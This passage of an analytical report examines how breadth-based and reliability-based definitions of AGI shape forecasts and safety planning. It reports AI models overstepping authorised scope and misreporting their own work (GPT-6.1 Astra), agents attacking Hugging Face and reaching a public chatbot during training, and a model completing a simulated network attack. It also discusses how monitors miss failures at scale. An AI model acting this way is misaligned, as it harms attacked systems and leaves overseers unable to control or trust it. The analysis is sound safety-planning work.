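In a forecast like Kokotajlo's, where AGI is only two years away, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% could double or triple the wait. It would make much less difference to a forecast with a median of 2050 if progress stayed fast. But this calculation is based on software tasks, and nobody has comparable curves for legal advice or medicine.

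### Eight tasks out of ten

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Marcus and Brundage made in December 2024, which works as a forecast based on breadth. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks he has more than about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000). Marcus and Brundage ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

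In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, though only 54 people had made a forecast.

The tasks fall into three groups:

- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies without obvious inventions, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
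- Two require an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: prize-quality books, prize-quality screenplays, Nobel-level discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

A system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the four hardest. But because the bet allows two failures, it is much easier to win than if it required all ten tasks. If AI had an independent 80% chance of doing each task, it would have a 68% chance of doing at least eight and only an 11% chance of doing all ten. One or two especially difficult tasks can't delay the result, so the last-domain argument applies only weakly.

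The bet also has a loose requirement for generality. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, but developers may tailor a system to each one, at a cost of around $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A judge can therefore accept adaptation that Metaculus's requirement for a "single unified" system might not allow.

Although the count measures breadth, several of the tasks also require strict reliability. For the mathematical task, the judges would test the system on 20 papers and require it to get all 20 right. A system needs a success rate of 96.6% per paper to have a 50% chance of doing that, and 99.5% to have a 90% chance. The coding task is stricter still. Panko found that a few percent of lines are wrong even after careful development by people. At that rate, a human programmer's 10,000 lines would contain hundreds of errors, so "bug-free" is far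 above the human standard.

If Brundage loses, it could be because AI lacked some of the abilities or because it had them but wasn't reliable enough. The final count wouldn't show which. The judges could help by publishing details of each failure, especially whether the system ever succeeded at the task and how often.

### Disagreement about progress

People who answer the same question still disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Forecasting Research Institute's early surveys and attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. A better definition could reduce both a little by removing doubt about what counts, but most of the questions already had definite criteria.

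In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each solution, so there is little room to argue about the standard, apart from the word "substantially".

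The question about eight-hour software tasks is even more precise, since it specifies the benchmark, the length and the success rate. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every four months from its April 2026 level, it would have reached eight hours in early 2027. The median expert forecast was 2030, which implies that progress will slow sharply, and the public's median was 2037. The gap of about three years between the trend and the expert median is as large as the estimated delay from requiring 99% reliability.

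The AI Futures Project's forecasters also share a definition. The project describes a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the model, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until an automated coder can replace the engineers. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

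A current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, delays the date to about spring 2030. If the uplift stays at his value of 2 but the doubling time is three and a half months, the group's estimate from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves up to late 2027. These dates differ by more than two years under the same definition.

Even within this group, the forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have not converged. Lifland lengthens his to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. When a reader pointed out that the gap had not narrowed, one of the forecasters replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

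A shared definition helps less if it is vague. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% said nobody could build it.

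These researchers were looking at the same systems, so the 22% and the rest must differ mainly about the definition or about what current systems can do. The poll didn't specify how wide the range must be or how often the system may fail, so someone who counts occasional success could answer "already" while someone who wants dependable work could answer "five years". Asking how often AI would have to succeed at each task would have helped separate these views. With only 103 respondents, the percentages are also rough.

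Disagreement about progress is clearer between groups. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. They found that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The second comparison is less useful because the two groups do different jobs, and Anthropic's many programmers work in a field where AI is unusually strong. Staff also know more about unreleased models than the public does, and have more reason to believe in their company's product.

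Recent results favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already published one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Forecasting benchmarks well over 18 months doesn't guarantee a good forecast of when AI will master the last occupation, but it is a reason to suspect that the panel's forecast of 2050 is too late, even for its own demanding definition.

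In November 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described another round of shortened timelines after a new report from METR. He distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks, and complains that people discussing timelines often mean different things. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He also thinks many of the forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

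## What each definition does to safety planning

A safety plan has to specify when its precautions begin. If they begin when AGI arrives, the start date depends on how AGI is defined, and some dangers arise before AGI under any definition.

The main difficulty is that an AI system can be dangerous years before it is dependable. An attacker who can tolerate many failures needs it to succeed only once, while a company that relies on its work without checking it needs it to succeed nearly every time.

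### One success in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a chain of 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which did not complete the chain in any attempt.

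If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | practically zero |
| 30% | 97% | 1 in 170,000 |
| 60% | 99.99% | 1 in 165 |
| 99% | practically certain | 90% |

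AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% makes ten successes in a row about a thousand times as likely, which matters to a company that wants to delegate such work, perhaps to test its own defences. The doubling hardly matters to a planner who worries about a single success, because the chance of at least one in ten attempts was already 97%, and most of the increase in danger came as the success rate rose from zero to 30%.

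Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Even at a 7% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 50%.

The 97% also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. If defenders noticed half of all failed attempts and then locked the attacker out permanently, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 97% to 46%. Limiting retries can therefore reduce the risk a great deal, even if the model is as capable as before. It helps less against an attacker who doesn't care which of ten companies to break into, because an attacker locked out of one can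 still try the others.

Someone who defines AGI by reliability would conclude that a model that fails seven times in ten can't do this job. By the earlier estimates for software tasks, going from 50% success to 99% takes roughly two to four years. A safety plan that started only once AGI was reliable would start about that late, and one that also required breadth could start even later.

A breadth criterion doesn't guarantee an earlier warning either. A system that could attack networks and do nothing else would never count as AGI under it, but would be just as dangerous to those networks. People who reject a single threshold have the most practical advice on misuse, which is to set a separate threshold for each danger.

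Reliability is a much better criterion than breadth for deciding when to stop supervising a system. A planner who relied on breadth could stop supervising agents that can do every task but still fail one time in ten.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions AGI in its opening statement of the company's mission, but its thresholds concern three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

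Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do but don't specify a success rate. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by using tools to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The word "many" requires some breadth within the field, but a model could meet the description while failing most of the time.

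OpenAI's testing method fits this wording. Its evaluators use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available harness. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone else may find a better way to use it. An employer who wanted to know how the model usually performs would test it quite differently.

The threshold for AI research depends indirectly on reliability. One sign of the Critical level is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An erratic research agent could hardly achieve that, because people would spend too much time finding and fixing its mistakes.

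The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also mixed thresholds that require reliability with thresholds that don't. One threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, which a model could cross even if it helped only some of the time. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which a model could hardly do if someone had to check everything it produced.

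A threshold that doesn't specify a success rate still needs a limit on attempts, since even random guessing works eventually. Planners could base the limit on how much likely attackers can afford to spend per success. At a 30% success rate, Mythos Preview needs an average of 3.3 attempts per success. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so a success took at most about 330 million tokens on average. AISI expects results to improve with larger budgets, so planners would have to revise the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

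Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability takes far more testing than showing that it has one. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Partial progress can give an earlier warning. For example, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps of the attack before any model had finished it.

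On 7 August, before it had a firm result, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it held back larger training runs until 28 August. The declaration of an "AGI era" came later in September, after these decisions.

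OpenAI is changing the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing costs. But the framework's levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

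Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is an average over a large amount of text, so it can't show which dangerous tasks a model can do or how often it succeeds at them. The other evaluations would have to measure both. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

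### Breadth and accuracy in the EU AI Act

European legislators put breadth and reliability in different parts of the AI Act. They defined a general-purpose model largely by its breadth. It must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They didn't specify how many tasks, or how often a model may fail and still count as competent.

Providers of some of these models have extra duties because the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Operations are easy to count, but their number indicates ability only roughly and doesn't indicate error rates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's models in this group and the frontier models that a Californian law regulates.

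The Act's duties on accuracy depend on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit generally counts as high-risk. Its provider has to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act gives no percentage, which is reasonable for a law that covers uses as different as marking exams and managing a water supply, but this leaves providers and the bodies that write technical standards to decide what "appropriate" means.

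This division makes sense because only the hiring tool has a fixed set of tasks on which to calculate a failure rate, but it leaves a gap. If a company uses a general-purpose model as an office agent that pays invoices and deletes old files, that use is probably not on the high-risk list, so the accuracy duties wouldn't apply, although other laws might.

### A million runs a day

Aviation regulators assess how bad a failure would be, then limit how often it may happen. Engineers follow a similar scheme in the international standard IEC 61508 when they build electronic safety systems for industry, such as emergency shutdowns. The industrial figures below apply to systems in continuous use.

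| Type of failure or system | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | about 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Aviation, hazardous failure | about 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Aviation, major failure | about 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Industry, strictest level | 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours |
| Industry, least strict level | 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours |

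An AI agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has reached four nines, far better than the agents in the reliability tests. If people run it a million times a day, it still fails 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. To average less than one failure a year, it would have to fail less than once in 365 million runs. If each run lasts an hour and each failure is dangerous, one failure in 10,000 runs is ten times the limit for the least strict industrial safety level and 100,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in aviation. Most failures of an office agent would be harmless, so the comparison with these limits is fair only for work in which a mistake can seriously hurt someone.

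Nobody could establish a failure rate as low as one in 365 million by testing alone. It takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, and about 1.1 billion to show that it fails less than once in 365 million. Aircraft engineers can't test for a billion hours either, so they combine parts whose failures are independent. If three such parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Three copies of one model would give much less protection, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

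Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration. The company doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges each time models become more capable. An aircraft part, by contrast, has a specification, and its designers can list most of the ways it could break.

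Monitoring can reduce the harm, but the monitor's errors also grow with scale. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the agent's 100 daily failures, so only one gets through. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the good runs, staff receive about 10,100 alerts a day, of which 99 are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days. Because about 99 of every 100 alerts would be false, the reviewers would probably stop checking them carefully.

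The speed of the response matters too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A service with a million runs a day would start more than 100,000 further runs in two and a half hours.

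### Staying within the authorised scope

Reliability of conduct, meaning how dependably a system stays within what people have authorised, needs its own measure. A test that scores only whether a report is finished would fail an agent that left it unfinished, but pass one that finished it by using an account without permission.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on these grounds in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October as a system that could handle more complex work with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back, and that it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope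 and on how it reported its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. An AGI criterion that measures reliability by how often a system completes its tasks could have rated GPT-6.1 Astra above its predecessor, even though OpenAI thought it unfit to release.

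The *Preparedness Framework* lists reliable conduct among its safeguards rather than its danger thresholds. OpenAI can argue that a capable model won't cause severe harm on its own by claiming that the model "consistently" applies human values in unfamiliar settings, or "consistently" follows instructions even when they are vague. It can also argue that the model can't act alone or lacks the access it would need. OpenAI promises to set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the framework gives no general failure rate.

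Without a failure rate, a developer and a user can form very different impressions of the same model. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions once in 1,000 runs. Someone who uses it 20 times a day will see this about once every 50 days and may well consider it a fluke. A developer with a million runs a day will have about 1,000 cases daily.

A count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate unless the total number of runs is also known. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control". Even if a court accepts all 80, the failure rate would be far higher if they occurred in 10,000 runs than in ten billion. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, deep access to its models and monitoring systems, and they would be in a good position to publish the number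 of runs.

### Erratic failures and steady goals

Planners also need to know whether a system fails in the same way each time. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs corrects random errors but not consistent ones. Consistent errors are easier to find, though, because a single test under the right conditions will expose them. An error that occurs at random once in 10,000 runs can easily go unnoticed through thousands of tests.

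Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure dominates. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

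Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Over many pass-or-fail tests, it equals the chance that the model would pass a failed test on a second attempt. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² comes from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. Error-incoherence is 0.9 for Agent A, which succeeds 90% of the time on everything, and 0 for Agent B, which always fails the same tasks.

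Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming, and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but their errors were more scattered.

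Model size had a less regular effect. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent usually can't average actions it has already taken.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. One of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), had proposed this earlier, arguing that fears of misaligned AI assume a "supercoherent" machine, whereas people, the most intelligent creatures we know, are a "hot mess" of shifting and conflicting aims.

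The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* accepts that errors may become more scattered as tasks get longer, but rejects the inference. It points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never failed. Likewise, agent A's error-incoherence would rise from 0.9 to 0.999 if its success rate rose to 99.9%. The post also objects that in most of the experiments errors stayed as consistent or became more consistent as models grew, and that the study leaves out models that deceive their developers.

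A member of the research team replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", which the revised paper replaces with "error-incoherence". The revised abstract still includes the prediction about wrong goals.

AISI's results show why that prediction doesn't follow. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and failed in the other seven, but testers had given it the same goal every time. An agent can fail for many different reasons while still pursuing one goal. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the related point that people constantly sabotage themselves and still control what happens to gorillas.

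Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that, because their tasks had clear right answers, they couldn't study models trained towards a badly chosen goal. They worry that this kind of systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. The study is also limited to models from 2025. Given these limits, it is a good reason to plan for erratic failures in long tasks, but not to stop planning for systematic ones.

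### When reliability increases the danger

More reliable systems could be more dangerous because people check them less and because, if they pursue a wrong goal, they are more likely to achieve it.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of a million runs, and staff review every run and catch 90% of the failures. Of 10,000 failures, 1,000 get through. A new version fails only 0.1% of the time, so staff review only one run in ten. Of the 1,000 failures in another million runs, about 100 are in the reviewed runs and staff catch 90 of those, so 910 get through. The agent is ten times as reliable, but the company is only slightly safer, with 9% fewer failures getting through. Cutting reviews may have saved a lot of money, and that can be a reasonable choice, but it gave up most of the safety gain from the better agent.

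The second danger is that a reliable agent with a harmful aim can complete a long plan. Errors compound in any long plan, so an unreliable agent with the same aim will usually fail because of its own mistakes.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can become more dependable without behaving better. In the airline tests, newer models completed more tasks and broke far fewer rules than Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-6.1 Astra, however, both completed more and overstepped more. Mint also reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. One possible explanation is that an airline booking offers few ways to overstep, while a long, open-ended task offers many, and a persistent agent will run into more of them. If so, good conduct on short tasks is weak evidence of good conduct on long ones.

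Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system, one that acts as people intend, could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. InfoCom reports that OpenAI finds its models harder to monitor as they become more capable, and wants the criteria for passing the first common limit to focus on whether people can still monitor them.

None of this is an argument for keeping AI unreliable. An erratic agent in a hospital harms patients whether or not it has a goal, and unreliability is weak protection against anyone willing to try again, as Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 show. But a higher success rate alone doesn't justify less supervision. In the reviewer example, cutting checks to one run in ten leaves people no worse off only if failures fall at least ninefold. The company would have to measure the fall in unauthorised actions separately, because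 an agent that finishes more of its work may also overstep its permissions more often.
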